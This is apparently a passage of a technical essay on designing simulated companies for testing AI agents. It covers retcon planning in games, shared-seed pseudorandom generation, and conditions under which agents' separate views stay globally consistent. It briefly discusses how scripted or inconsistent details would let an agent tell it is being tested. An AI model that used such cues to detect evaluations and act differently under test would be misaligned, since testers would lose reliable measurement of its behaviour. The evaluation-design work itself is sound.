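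### Which shortcuts viewers notice

The designer of a simulator that can't do everything well needs to know which errors matter most. Sunshine-Hill addresses this problem in a chapter of Game AI Pro (2013), a book for game programmers. The chapter describes the LOD ("level of detail") Trader, which controls several kinds of detail at once. Sunshine-Hill bases the choice of what to simplify on "breaks in realism", the moments when a character stops being believable.

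The most obvious break is an unrealistic state, such as a man who keeps running against a wall, which a player can spot at a glance. Slightly subtler is a fundamental discontinuity, where a character's present state is incompatible with what the player remembers, such as a shopkeeper who had a beard a minute ago and is now clean-shaven. The pedestrian who turns at random forever is subtler still, because each turn looks normal and only a player who watches for a long time will notice that he isn't heading anywhere.

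The ranking changes when the viewer is an AI agent reading text. People have trouble noticing a discontinuity because they have to remember what they saw earlier, and a player who passed the shopkeeper an hour ago has probably forgotten the beard. Similarly, Sunshine-Hill and Badler's program can delete a street because a returning player expects to find different people there. An agent that keeps its transcript can compare Monday's delivery date with Friday's word for word, so in the company a discontinuity is among the easiest errors to catch. Aimless behaviour over a long period is also easier to catch if the agent can read the whole history at once.

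### Rewriting what nobody saw

Alibi generation only fills in blanks, but some storytelling programs also change events already settled, provided the player hasn't seen them. Fans of fiction call this Schrödinger's gun, after the physicist's cat that is neither alive nor dead until someone looks, and Chekhov's advice that a gun shown on stage must eventually matter. A stage musical based on Dickens's unfinished novel about Edwin Drood works this way. The audience votes on the murderer, and every performance runs the same until the final scene, which must fit all the earlier ones whoever wins.

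Robertson and Young (2014), in *Finding Schrödinger’s Gun*, built a program that finds such rewrites automatically. It begins with a plan, which is a set of events leading to an ending that the author wants. Each event has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. A player can wreck the plan by undoing something that a later event needs. Earlier programs responded by replanning only what came after the player's action. Robertson and Young's program can also replan what came before, in these steps:

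1. Mark what the player's character could have seen. The program uses a few observation axioms: a character observes everything at their current location, observes the actions of anyone they observe, and observes the properties of any object they observe. If the order of events is open, an event counts as seen when the character would see it in any possible order.
2. Find the visible traces of unseen events. For each event that the character missed, the program lists the effects the character could notice later, and when.
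3. When the player's action breaks the plan, delete the later events that depended on what it broke, along with every unseen event before it.
4. Protect the traces. If the character saw an effect of a deleted event, the program makes that effect a requirement at the moment when the character saw it, so the new plan has to bring it about some other way.
5. Search for a new plan that reaches the author's ending. The program may insert new events into the past only if the character would not have seen them and if their effects agree with what the character did see.

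Robertson and Young adapt a scene from the film *The Dark Knight*. The Joker has kidnapped Harvey and Rachel and tells Batman the two addresses, but not who is where. Batman can reach only one of them, and the author wants Rachel to die. In the original plan, Harvey is at Avenue X, and Batman goes there and saves him. If the player has Batman drive to 52nd Street instead, the older method cannot reach that ending, because Rachel is there and Batman will save her. Robertson and Young's program can still reach it because Batman saw neither kidnapping. It replaces both kidnappings with versions in which the victims' locations are swapped, so Batman arrives at 52nd Street and finds Harvey.

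The program works out its responses before play begins, which took 5.54 seconds for this small story with only three kinds of action. Step 1 goes through every possible order of the events, and the number of orders grows very quickly when many events could happen in any sequence.

Step 4 is the most useful part for the company. Suppose the simulator's record has a forklift driver moving the brackets from shelf 12 to the yard, and the warehouse agent has seen the empty shelf but not the driver. The simulator can still change the cause to a theft or a wrongly recorded shelf number, but it cannot put the brackets back on the shelf at the time the agent looked.

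### Consistent, but not fair

The Batman story agrees with everything the player sees, but it breaks Sunshine-Hill and Badler's rule because the program picks the location for Rachel that makes the player fail, instead of drawing one at random from the possibilities. A player can't detect this by playing once. But if someone plays ten times, choosing an address by coin toss each time, and never finds Rachel, they have seen a result that would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000 if her location were drawn at random.

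Robertson and Young give examples from commercial games. In *inFAMOUS*, the player must choose which of two towers to save, and whichever they pick turns out to be wrong. In the text adventure based on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the player has to collect ten tools, one of which will matter at the end. If the player leaves any behind, the one that matters is always among them.

This is harmless in entertainment, but it can ruin a test. If a tester wants to know whether a finance agent checks the riskiest invoice first, the simulator can't be allowed to put the forgery in whichever invoice the agent leaves until later. The documents would all be consistent with each other, but the result wouldn't measure the agent's judgement. The simulator has to either fix the forgery's location before the agent chooses or draw it later in a way that doesn't depend on the choice.

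*A Model of Superposed States*, a later paper by Robertson and Young, openly treats the storyteller as the player's opponent. The player may wander outside the limits the author has set, and the system tries to prevent this by moving the game world between alternate states. That is a reasonable aim for a storyteller, but a tester's simulator should respond to what the agent does only where the world itself would.

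### Seeing and working out

A narrower limit of the observation axioms is that they cover what a character perceives at a location but not what the character can deduce. This matters more when several agents talk. Under these axioms the simulator could still issue the impossible freight bill for the brackets, because no agent had observed the weight of the load.

Robertson and Young's axioms would also miss facts that an agent learns from a colleague's message without being nearby. They expected gaps like this and describe the axioms as a starting set that designers can replace to suit each story. A rule that a character knows whatever it reads in a message would be simple to add. A rule for deduction is much harder, since the program would need to work out everything that follows from what the characters have seen. Their program also tracks only one player. For three agents who talk, it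 would have to protect everything that any of them had seen, and whatever follows from all of it together.

### Letting a language model revise the story

Language models can rewrite hidden facts without a formal plan, and Gwern Branwen proposes a way to do this in *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning*. A retcon, short for "retroactive continuity", gives earlier episodes of a story a new explanation. Branwen complains that text adventures run by language models settle their hidden facts too early. When the player wanders away from the intended plot, the model has to contradict itself, let the story drift, or push the player back.

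In the scheme Branwen proposes, the program keeps a canon of what the player has seen, said, done, inferred or been told, and treats everything else as provisional. At intervals, the model generates several explanations of the story so far and continues each one into a possible future. It scores them on qualities such as coherence, believable characters and the absence of wild coincidences, then condenses the best into a short card listing the hidden facts, what each character knows, and which contradictions to avoid. It discards the detailed future plot so that it won't treat every trivial event as a clue to that plot. Branwen knew of no earlier attempt to do this with language models and reports no trial.

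Like alibi generation, the scheme reasons backwards from what the player saw to what might explain it. But it picks the best explanation instead of drawing one at random, and it judges explanations partly by how much of what the player has met becomes important later. Real offices are full of details that never become important. An agent working in a company where every odd invoice and passing remark turned out to matter would have reason to suspect that someone had scripted it, much as the UK testers found that overly convenient tools made a scenario look fake. A tester who borrowed the scheme would do better to score the explanations by probability alone and then draw one at random in proportion to those scores.

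Branwen's main worry is a "rubber reality", in which nothing hidden is ever settled. In a mystery game, the program can't keep changing the culprit once the player has examined the clues, because the clues would no longer be evidence of anything. The proposed remedy is a commitment budget. What the player has observed is fixed, hidden facts that have left visible consequences are hard to change, and hidden facts that have affected nothing are easy to change. This is looser than Robertson and Young's fourth step, which allows any change to an unseen cause as long as its visible effects survive, but unlike that step it accounts for whether the new explanations are plausible together. If a culprit left muddy footprints, a train ticket and a nervous alibi, the program can't easily substitute another, even if it finds a separate excuse for each clue, because three separate excuses make an unlikely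 story.

Counting inferences as part of the canon also goes beyond the observation axioms, though the proposal gives no method for finding them. A player's transcript records what the player typed, so it may not show a conclusion the player hasn't acted on. When agents keep their transcripts, even a correct list of the inferences made so far would not be enough, because an agent can draw new ones from old records. The finance agent might reread a month-old bill on Friday and only then see what it implies about a fact that the simulator revised on Wednesday.

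## Can separate generators agree without talking to each other?

Until now, one simulator has served every agent and consulted one record of commitments. A tester may prefer to run a separate generator beside each agent, perhaps on different machines. If the warehouse agent and the finance agent both ask when the brackets will arrive, each generator would then have to check with the other before answering. A shared seed makes this unnecessary. The seed is a secret random value, every generator holds a copy, and each one computes

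value = F(seed, name of the fact),

where F is a fixed program whose output looks random. F(seed, "arrival day, order 4417") is the same number on both machines, so both agents read Thursday. Neither generator has to store the answer, because it can compute it again.

Games can already compute the height of the ground at any point from a seed and the point's coordinates, as Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) explain in *Infinite Worlds from One Example*. Machines with the same seed therefore produce the same world, whatever order they compute it in.

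F should be a pseudorandom function, meaning that no observer who lacks the seed and has a realistic amount of computing time can tell its outputs from independent random numbers, one for each input. A pseudorandom permutation is a reordering of a list, computed from a seed, that such an observer can't tell from a random shuffle.

To make one truck in ten late, the generators turn F's output into a number between 0 and 1 and mark the truck late if the number is below 0.1. The seed fixes all these values before the test starts, so the details are drawn fairly without the generators having to calculate anything from what the agents have seen. The seed also fixes which invoice is forged before the finance agent chooses one to check.

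The generators have to name facts the same way. If one looks up "arrival day, order 4417" and the other looks up "delivery date of the brackets", they get unrelated numbers.

### A hundred people on leave

Suppose the company has 10,000 employees and its staff report puts exactly 100 of them on leave. The generators could give each employee an independent 1% chance, using F(seed, "leave, employee 4417") and so on. They would agree about every employee, but the total would typically miss 100 by about 10, since the standard deviation is

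√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10.

The number of people on leave would be exactly 100 only about 4% of the time. An agent that exports the staff list and counts 91 on leave has found an error, even though no two answers about the same person conflict.

One fix is to go through the list in order and keep a running count of the employees on leave. *Shuffling Cards When You Are of Very Little Brain* (2025) describes this method for strings with equal numbers of ones and zeros. In the employee example, if the program has put k people on leave before it reaches employee t, it puts employee t on leave with probability (100 − k) ÷ (10,000 − t + 1). The total is always exactly 100, but the program must work through the first 8,999 employees before it can answer a question about employee 9,000.

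A pseudorandom permutation avoids the queue. It shuffles the employees, numbered from 0 to 9,999, and the 100 who land in places 0 to 99 are on leave. The generator can check any employee directly by computing their place in the shuffle. To list everyone on leave, it runs the shuffle backwards from those 100 places.

The generator can do this without storing the shuffled list. It splits an employee's number into two halves, a and b, and replaces them with

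(b, a + F(seed, b)), keeping only the last two digits of the sum.

For employee 4417, a is 44 and b is 17. If F gives 71, the sum is 115, of which we keep the last two digits, so the new number is 1715. Anyone with the seed can reverse this step by reading off the 17, computing the 71 again and subtracting it, so no two employees get the same new number. After several rounds, each with its own version of F, the result looks like a random shuffle. For only 10,000 employees, each generator could just shuffle the whole list from the seed. The method is more useful for a list too long to write out, such as every account at a large bank.

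Relations that run both ways need similar care. Suppose every employee shares an office with exactly one other. If the generators draw each person's office-mate separately, employee 4417 may share with 0032 while 0032 shares with 7120. Instead, they can shuffle all the employees with a second permutation and give places 0 and 1 the first office, places 2 and 3 the next, and so on. If 4417 lands in place 2860, the office-mate is whoever lands in place 2861, and the same calculation for that person returns 4417.

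### Looking right and being right

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Nussboim (2010), in *On the Implementation of Huge Random Objects*, developed a general theory of such methods. They start with a specification, an ideal program with unlimited time that draws the entire object at random and answers questions about it. An implementation is a fast program that answers the same questions from a seed. They judge it by two standards:

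- Indistinguishability: no efficient observer can tell the implementation from the specification by asking questions.
- Truthfulness: every object that the implementation can produce is one that the specification could have produced.

An agent that asks about 50 employees has almost no chance of telling independent 1% draws from the shuffle, but only the shuffle is truthful. If the list is too long for anyone to count, the error in the independent draws could go unnoticed indefinitely. Goldreich and colleagues argue that such errors still matter because another party may have more computing power or know the seed, and a later application may examine the object far more thoroughly than the first experiments did. A tester who tries out a world on a weak agent and then puts a stronger one in it faces the same risk.

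Their example of a connected network shows how an implementation can be truthful without anyone noticing the extra structure. Suppose each pair of people in a huge organisation is acquainted with probability one half, and everyone must be able to reach everyone else through a chain of acquaintances. A truly random network is almost certain to be connected, but a pseudorandom one might not be, because F could leave one person with no acquaintances for every seed, and no observer would find that person among so many.

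Goldreich and colleagues therefore add a hidden chain so that the network is always connected. A pseudorandom permutation puts everyone in a secret order, and two people are acquainted if F makes them so or if they are next to each other in that order. In a network of a million people, only two in every million pairs are on the chain, and F would have made half of those acquainted anyway, so an observer with a limited number of questions is unlikely to notice the chain.

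Replacing true randomness with a short seed relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

### Totals that match the entries

Another of their constructions lets an agent see a total before the generator has produced the entries. For example, a year might have 1,024 deliveries, each with a one in ten chance of being late. The generator first draws the total number of late deliveries, say 98. It divides this total between the first 512 deliveries and the last 512, then divides each half's count in the same way, and so on down to single deliveries.

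Each division has to be random in the right way. If T of M deliveries are late, the first half should contain l of them with probability

C(M/2, l) × C(M/2, T − l) ÷ C(M, T),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. With 4 late deliveries out of 8, the halves get two each 51% of the time, and all four fall in the first half 1.4% of the time.

The generator takes the randomness for each division from F, using the name of that stretch of the year, so separate generators make the same divisions. To find out whether delivery 700 was late, a generator follows one path from the yearly total down to that delivery, which takes 11 draws. Finding the total for the first half of the year takes two draws. The finance agent can read the annual figure in January and the warehouse agent can check one delivery in June, and their answers will be consistent.

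This works for consecutive deliveries, but an agent with a spreadsheet can also filter deliveries by any combination of attributes, such as fragile, insured and sent at a weekend. Goldreich and colleagues left a simple version of this problem open, in which the program reports only whether the sum of the matching entries is odd or even. Bogdanov and Wee later solved it with a program that stores every earlier question and answer. Nobody had a solution that worked from a seed alone when Goldreich and colleagues' paper appeared in 2010.

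### Answers that don't depend on the order of questions

A program that remembers earlier answers can serve all the agents from one place, but two separate copies would receive different questions and could drift apart. Biswas, Rubinfeld and Yodpinyanee (2020), in *Local Access to Huge Random Objects through Partial Sampling*, therefore defined a version without memory. Dong and Mani (2024), in *Random local access for sampling k-SAT solutions*, call this random local access. The program receives a description of the problem and a supply of shared random bits, and it must meet three conditions:

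1. All its answers describe one object X, which depends only on the description and the shared bits.
2. Over all possible random bits, the distribution of X is very close to the one specified.
3. Answering a question takes much less work than building X.

The order and content of the questions can't affect X, so copies with the same bits agree without communicating.

Local computation algorithms are older and less demanding. They also answer questions about one valid solution without building all of it, but any valid solution will do, and it needn't be a fair draw. In some early versions, the answers depended on the order of the questions. *Space-efficient Local Computation Algorithms* (2011) discusses one that gives each item one of two colours so that no group in a given collection is all one colour. A company would have this problem if it assigned staff to day and night shifts and wanted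 every committee to have members on both. The original method coloured people in the order they were asked about, so it had to store every answer. The later method gives each person a pseudorandom rank and colours them in order of rank instead.

Biswas and colleagues built fast generators for random networks, but these mostly still need memory. Suppose that each pair among a million people is acquainted with probability 1 in 1,000. Deciding whether two named people know each other takes one random draw. Listing Ana's acquaintances is harder, because checking people one at a time takes about 1,000 draws to find each acquaintance. The program instead draws the number of strangers to skip before the next acquaintance. If it jumps from person 200 to person 1,150, it has also settled that the 949 people in between don't know Ana, so their own lists have to leave her out. The program records enough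 to keep its later answers consistent with this. The time per question grows only as the cube of the logarithm of the number of people, but separate copies of the program would need to share the record to agree.

Biswas and colleagues did generate two kinds of random structure without memory: networks with one-way links that are more likely between neighbours, and random colourings. In a colouring, linked items must differ, much as neighbouring warehouses need different radio channels. Their method simulates a series of rounds. In each round, every warehouse draws a random channel and switches to it unless a neighbour is already using it or has drawn it too. For a million warehouses, about 55 rounds bring the result within 1% of a uniformly random valid assignment.

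To answer a question about one warehouse, the program works backwards from that warehouse and follows only the neighbours that at some point proposed the same channel. It can do this without running all those rounds because every proposal is in the shared random bits. The proof requires at least nine times as many channels as any warehouse has neighbours. With up to 10 neighbours, that means at least 90 channels, although a valid assignment always exists with 11.

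Dong and Mani extended random local access to logical constraints. In a k-SAT problem, every variable is true or false, and each constraint requires at least one of k conditions on different variables to hold. For instance, a company might require at least one of k named managers to be on call. Their program finds the value of one variable in a random solution, and its average running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of variables. It first sets some variables that are each about equally likely to be true or false, chosen so that the rest are very likely to fall into small clusters. It then solves only the cluster containing the requested variable.

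This works only if each variable appears in at most about 2^(k/400) constraints, which is two when k is 400, ignoring constant factors. Without the fairness requirement, a local computation algorithm that may return any valid solution can handle about 2^(k/10) constraints per variable, or roughly a trillion for the same k. No realistic company has rules that list 400 managers each.

Researchers have since removed the small remaining error for some problems in which each variable depends on its neighbours. *Local Gibbs sampling beyond local uniformity* (2025) treats the present as the end of an infinitely long series of random updates. To find a variable's current value, the program goes back to that variable's last update and then to whatever that update depended on, keeping a table of the updates it has already resolved. Any set of variables it returns has exactly the right distribution.

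### Facts that reach a long way

Two generators with the same seed can agree on every answer and still produce a world that doesn't fit together, as happened with the 91 people on leave. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi proved a general result like this in November 2026. They studied programs that draw an endless picture from one small example. Every small window of the picture, three cells by three in their experiments, must also occur in the example. Each cell's colour depends on the random numbers assigned to cells within a distance r.

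In a picture of a brick wall, the mortar lines have to run straight, so every cell in a row must agree on where the row lies between them. Two distant cells use different random numbers and choose independently. When they disagree, there must be a break somewhere between them. In the simplest case, if the commonest position accounts for a share s of the cells, the share of forbidden windows is at least

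(1 − s) ÷ (2r + 4).

When s is one quarter and r is 32, at least 1.1% of the windows are wrong. Increasing r reduces the errors but never eliminates them, unless the picture's mix of positions differs from the example's.

The remedy is to give all the cells in a row some shared randomness. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested this on 12 examples in which their program had found a quantity that must agree over long distances and could supply it. With this shared information, one kind of learned generator produced valid pictures for 10 of the examples and another kind for 8. With only independent random numbers, neither succeeded on any. Pictures counted as valid if no more than one window in a thousand was still forbidden after a repair program had fixed what it could, and the repairs were often extensive.

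The snowstorm that delays several trucks has the same structure. Each truck's delay has to depend on both F(seed, "weather, northern road, 14 January") and F(seed, name of the truck), so somebody must realise in advance that the trucks share the weather.

### What a seed can't settle

Each kind of structure needs its own construction, and constructions that work separately may not work when combined. Suppose the company does not allow office-mates to be on leave at the same time. The two shuffles described earlier would break this rule for about two seeds in five. The generators could instead shuffle the 5,000 offices, take the first 100, and use F to choose one person from each. This fix is simple, but somebody has to think of it, and the next rule may need a different one.

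Small changes can make a problem much harder. The method of dividing totals can track a bank balance that rises or falls by one unit at a time. To keep that balance from ever falling below zero, Biswas and colleagues needed a much more complicated method, with memory. In *Local Access to Random Walks*, Biswas, Pyne and Rubinfeld (2021) needed yet another method to track someone wandering at random through a network. Goldreich and colleagues also proved that some specifications have no good implementation if one-way functions exist. An example would be a simulated service that could break any code an agent submitted, since the simulator would have to break the code itself.

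The guarantees also require an exact description of the distribution. "Exactly 100 of 10,000, chosen at random" is such a description, but nobody has one for how a supplier apologises for a late delivery. Giving two copies of a language model the same random seed doesn't help much, because each copy has seen a different conversation, so the same random numbers can lead to different words. Ordinary code could compute the facts from the seed and leave only the wording to the models.

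A seed fixes the world's starting state, but not what agents do to it. If the purchasing agent cancels order 4417, the warehouse agent's generator will keep computing Thursday as the order's date until it receives news of the cancellation. With a seed, the record of commitments can be much shorter because it has to hold only what agents have changed, but every generator whose answers depend on a change still needs to receive it. If two agents try to book the last truck at the same moment, neither generator can safely confirm the booking until it receives news of the other request.

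## Is it enough that every pair of agents agrees?

Three agents have each read a different log of the same morning at the warehouse. In the purchasing agent's log, the unloading started before the stock count. In the warehouse agent's log, the stock count started before the payment run, and in the finance agent's log, the payment run started before the unloading. Any two of these logs can be true together, but if all three were true, the unloading would have started before itself.

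The logs are pairwise consistent, because any two of them can be true together, but they are not globally consistent, because they cannot all be true at once. A simulator could easily produce such logs. If it wrote the finance agent's log last and compared it with each earlier log separately, it would find no conflict.

Clock times would have prevented this. Suppose the first log records the unloading at 9:00 and the count at 9:30, and the second records the count at 9:30 and the payment run at 10:00. A third log that agrees with both must record the unloading at 9:00 and the payment run at 10:00, so it can't reverse their order. In general, if agents have seen only definite values, and every two agents agree on the values they share, their views always combine into one list. For each fact, the list can take the value from any agent who has seen it, because they all saw the same value.

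*6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026), a paper on AI agents in mobile networks, relies on this property to check agents' beliefs link by link. Two neighbouring agents agree if one holds the scores 80 and 57 and the other holds 44, 80 and 57, because the first has no score that conflicts with the 44. A tester should also directly compare agents that share a fact but have no link, because checking each of them against an agent that has never seen the fact can't reveal a disagreement about it.

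Pairwise agreement is no longer enough when agents hold relations between facts, as with the logs, or frequencies over many observations. It is also not enough when the world has to obey laws that connect the values.

### Equal, different, equal

*Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) gives a small example with tables. In the company, let a, b and c be three yes-or-no facts about each day: whether the dock opened, whether the night shift worked, and whether the yard gate was locked. Each agent has a report on two of these facts. The report lists the combinations that have occurred, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but gives no dates, so the agents can't match up individual days.

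| Report | Facts covered | Combinations that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | a, b | 00 and 11 (always equal) |
| Warehouse | b, c | 01 and 10 (always different) |
| Finance | a, c | 00 and 11 (always equal) |

Reports of this kind are globally consistent if there is a single table of all the facts from which keeping only one report's columns always leaves exactly the combinations in that report. Two reports are consistent if such a table exists for those two.

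Each pair passes. Writing the facts in the order a, b, c:

- Purchasing and warehouse fit a table with the days 001 and 110.
- Purchasing and finance fit a table with the days 000 and 111.
- Warehouse and finance fit a table with the days 010 and 101.

To match all three reports, every day in the table would need a = b and a = c, and therefore b = c. But b and c always differ in the warehouse report. No day can satisfy all three reports, so the table would have to be empty, and an empty table can't reproduce reports that each contain two combinations.

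This definition is stricter than the one for the logs, which required only that some world make them all true. Suppose one report shows that the dock opened on some days and not on others, while a second shows that it opened every day. They are compatible under the looser definition, because both allow a day on which the dock opened. They are incompatible under the stricter one, because no single set of days could produce both reports. The stricter definition suits records of many events, while the looser one suits statements about a single event, where each row of a table is a possibility that remains open.

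### Chains and triangles

Whether this kind of failure can happen depends on which facts each view covers. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983) proved in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* that pairwise consistency in the strict sense guarantees global consistency, whatever the tables contain, exactly when the pattern of overlaps is acyclic.

A pattern is acyclic if its views can be ordered so that whatever each new view shares with the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier view. A chain of three views that cover the facts AB, BC and CD is acyclic, because the second shares only B with the first, and the third shares only C with the second. In the triangle AB, BC, CA, the third view shares both C and A with the earlier ones, and neither earlier view contains both. The other orders fail in the same way, so the triangle is not acyclic.

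The chain works because the views can be joined one at a time. The reports on AB and BC contain the same values of B, so every row of each report matches at least one row of the other. Joining the matching rows gives a table for ABC that reproduces both reports. This table has the same values of C as the report on BC, and so the same values as the report on CD, which can then be joined in the same way.

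In the triangle, the last step can fail. Gluing AB to BC limits which combinations of A and C can occur, but the pairwise checks covered A and C only separately. Some triangles still fit together, such as one in which all three reports are "always equal", but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

For larger patterns, Graham's algorithm is a simple test for acyclicity. It repeatedly crosses out any fact that appears in only one view and any view that lies entirely inside another. The pattern is acyclic if nothing remains. Budroni, Miklin and Chaves (2016), in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals*, apply it to a pattern of three views with six facts. Crossing out the three facts that appear only once leaves the triangle BC, BE and CE, where the algorithm stops. If they add a fourth view covering B, C and E, the algorithm crosses out everything.

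Adding a view can therefore remove a cycle, but the new view's table must agree with each of the other views. For the equal-and-different reports, no such table exists, so the simulator runs into the contradiction when it tries to write one, before any agent can find it.

Checking groups larger than pairs can also miss contradictions. Suppose eleven logs cover eleven tasks. Each of the first ten records that one task started before the next, and the last records that the eleventh task started before the first. Any ten of these logs can be true together, so a simulator that checked every group of ten would still miss the contradiction among all eleven. *Global Coherence* (2026), which applies the theorem to teams of AI agents, concludes that no fixed group size is enough for every set of constraints.

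Sometimes no single part of such a loop is obviously at fault. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, describe a ring of yes-or-no facts in which a claim links each fact to the next as either the same or its opposite. The ring is consistent if the number of opposites is even, so reversing any single claim switches the whole set between consistent and inconsistent.

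### When the reports contain frequencies

Two decades before the database theorem, Vorob'ev (1962) answered the same question for probabilities in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*. He calls two distributions consistent if they give the same probability to every event that both cover. Vorob'ev proved that every consistent family extends to one overall distribution exactly when the pattern is "regular". In a second paper, *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) proved that regular patterns are the same as acyclic ones.

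Frequencies can conflict even when the lists of combinations don't. Suppose the warehouse has three loading docks, each busy on half of all mornings. The purchasing agent has a report on docks A and B, the warehouse agent on B and C, and the finance agent on A and C. Each report covers the same 200 mornings, again without dates. In each report, exactly one of the two docks was busy on 160 mornings, both were busy on 20, and neither was busy on 20.

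All the reports agree about how often each dock was busy, and every combination of busy and idle occurs in each of them. But on any morning, at most two of the three pairs of docks can differ, with one dock busy and the other idle. That allows at most 400 differences over 200 mornings, but the reports contain 480 in total.

If the simulator had written only the first two reports, it could have combined them using

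P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) ÷ P(b).

This amounts to drawing a morning for docks A and B from the first report, then drawing dock C from the second report, given what dock B was doing. Dock C differs from dock A when exactly one of the two pairs AB and BC differs, which has probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The finance agent's report should then show a difference on about 64 mornings instead of 160. Other figures are possible, but none above 80. Atserias and Kolaitis explain that, of all the distributions that fit both reports, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy. This means it adds no connection between docks A and C beyond the one that runs through dock B, so it is a sensible default when the simulator has no other information about those two docks.

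The formula can produce half a delivery when the reports contain small whole numbers. This doesn't matter for acyclic patterns. In their paper on bag consistency, Atserias and Kolaitis proved that two tables of counts always have a whole-number combination if their totals agree on the facts they share. The views in an acyclic pattern can then be joined one at a time, as before.

### Laws that connect the values

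The carrier's bill for the brackets was impossible only because the world must obey the law

load = weight of one bracket × number of brackets.

The values the agents had seen (2 kilograms, 400 brackets and 500 kilograms) can be put in a single list. Any two of them are compatible with this law, because the third quantity could take a value that fits them.

Database designers have a similar problem. They call a design independent if enforcing the rules within each table separately also enforces them for the whole database. According to Wang, Zhang and Chau, in *Weakly Independent Database Schemes*, no design is independent if it has a rule by which the values in some tables determine a value in another. The bracket law is such a rule.

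One remedy is to treat the law as a fourth table that lists every combination of bracket weight, count and load the arithmetic allows. The simulator crosses out rows with a bracket weight other than 2 kilograms, then rows with a count other than 400. Only the row (2, 400, 800) remains, and it doesn't match the carrier's bill.

Each step compares only two tables, but its result carries over to the next. Separate pairwise checks would have found no contradiction. Databases use the same operation, called a semijoin, which keeps the rows of one table that match at least one row of another. Kolaitis (2026) explains in *Semijoins of Annotated Relations* that a fixed sequence of semijoins can make any collection of tables globally consistent exactly when the pattern is acyclic. If the reports contradict each other, as here, the sequence leaves every table empty.

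In a triangle, crossing out rows may not remove a contradiction. In the equal-and-different reports, every row has a partner in each of the other tables, so the semijoins cross out nothing and the contradiction remains. The method also works only for laws that somebody has written down. A finance agent may know that a truck can't carry more than its legal limit even if the simulator has no table for that limit.

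### How hard it is to check

Checking every pair of tables is quick when the pattern is acyclic. Honeyman, Ladner and Yannakakis proved in *Testing the universal instance assumption* (1980) that deciding global consistency is NP-complete for patterns in general. No known method is fast in every case, and finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other difficult problems.

Their proof translates a colouring problem into tables. Suppose the neighbouring warehouses that need different radio channels now have only three channels to share. For each pair of neighbours, a report lists the six ways to give them different channels. These reports are globally consistent exactly when there is a valid assignment for all the warehouses, since swapping the channels around in one valid assignment produces all six combinations for every pair. If four warehouses are all neighbours of one another,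 there are six reports. Any two of them are consistent with each other, but all six together are not, because four warehouses would need four channels. For a large network, nobody has a reliably quick way to tell whether the reports are globally consistent.

The problem is easier if the pattern is fixed in advance and only the contents of the tables grow. The simulator can then join all the tables and check whether each report can be recovered from the result. For three tables of 1,000 rows each, the joined table has at most a billion rows, which a computer can handle, but for ten such tables the limit is 10³⁰ rows.

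Consistency is harder to check when the agents hold counts. Suppose the purchasing agent has the number of orders by supplier and product, the warehouse agent has it by product and week, and the finance agent has it by supplier and week. Atserias and Kolaitis show that deciding whether any set of whole-number orders fits all three reports is NP-complete, both for this triangle and for every other cyclic pattern. If fractions of an order were allowed, linear programming would settle the question quickly.

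These results describe the worst cases, and many real collections of reports may be easy to check. A simulator can also avoid the problem by generating the individual orders first and then adding them up for each report. The difficulty arises when it writes the reports separately and must later check whether any set of orders could have produced them all.

When the commitments are sentences, a tester can ask a language model to look for contradictions. He et al. gave models sets of about 30 claims and asked them to find the largest subset of each without contradictions. The models often discarded too many claims. On one collection, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of those it should have kept.

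The same models then searched for each conflict by splitting the set of claims. If one half contains a contradiction, the search continues there. If only the whole set does, the search shrinks one half while holding the other fixed, then does the reverse. With this method, Opus 4.6 kept 97% of the right claims. The number of questions grows with the size of the conflict but only logarithmically with the number of claims, so the search could also find a three-way contradiction in a long record of commitments.

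The result is limited evidence that the method can handle loops, because every contradiction planted in that collection involved only two claims. On a second collection, with more complicated conflicts, Opus 4.6 kept 98% of the right claims when asked directly and 96% with the search. The method also depends on the model recognising a contradiction when given the relevant claims.

### How messages close a loop

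Suppose the purchasing agent's report relates order sizes to delivery days, the warehouse agent's relates delivery days to docks, and the finance agent's relates docks to handling fees. These reports form a chain, so the simulator can write all three by making each agree with the next. Then the purchasing agent suggests in a message that large orders cost more to handle, and the finance agent asks the carrier for a statement of fees by order size. This statement connects the ends of the chain to form a ring. The simulator now has to work out the statement from all three reports together, because checking it against each report separately could miss a contradiction.

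Agents who can message freely can ask for such a comparison at any time, and the number of possible loops grows quickly. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026), another paper on mobile networks, counts the independent loops in a connected network as

number of links − number of agents + 1.

Suppose every pair of agents compares clocks and agrees on the difference. For the clocks to be consistent, the differences around any loop of agents must add up to zero, and pairwise agreement doesn't guarantee this for any loop. Three agents form three pairs and one loop, while ten agents form 45 pairs and 36 independent loops.

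*Global Coherence* recommends arranging the overlaps as a tree where possible. One safe arrangement is a hub, in which every agent reconciles its information only with a coordinator that holds all the shared facts. The guarantee no longer holds if there is a cycle of reviews, or if three teams each share something with the other two. If a test is meant to show what agents do when they can talk to anyone, forcing every message through a coordinator changes the behaviour being tested. A coordinator that holds every shared fact is also close to being a single authoritative state.

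Limiting messages doesn't remove loops that already exist in the documents. If the finance agent reads all three of the morning's logs, it can find the contradiction without talking to anyone. Agents who have read one log each can find it by exchanging messages, which lets them combine what logicians call their distributed knowledge. A tester therefore has to check for cycles in the documents and tables the simulator has shown, as well as in the links between agents.

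## How do agents learn what they were never shown?

The purchasing agent orders 40 chairs at $50 each. Before they arrive, the warehouse agent counts 12 chairs in stock and the finance agent sees $61,300 in the bank. If the supplier delivers the whole order and the company pays for it, and nothing else happens, the stock should rise by 40 to 52 chairs and the balance should fall by $2,000 to $59,300.

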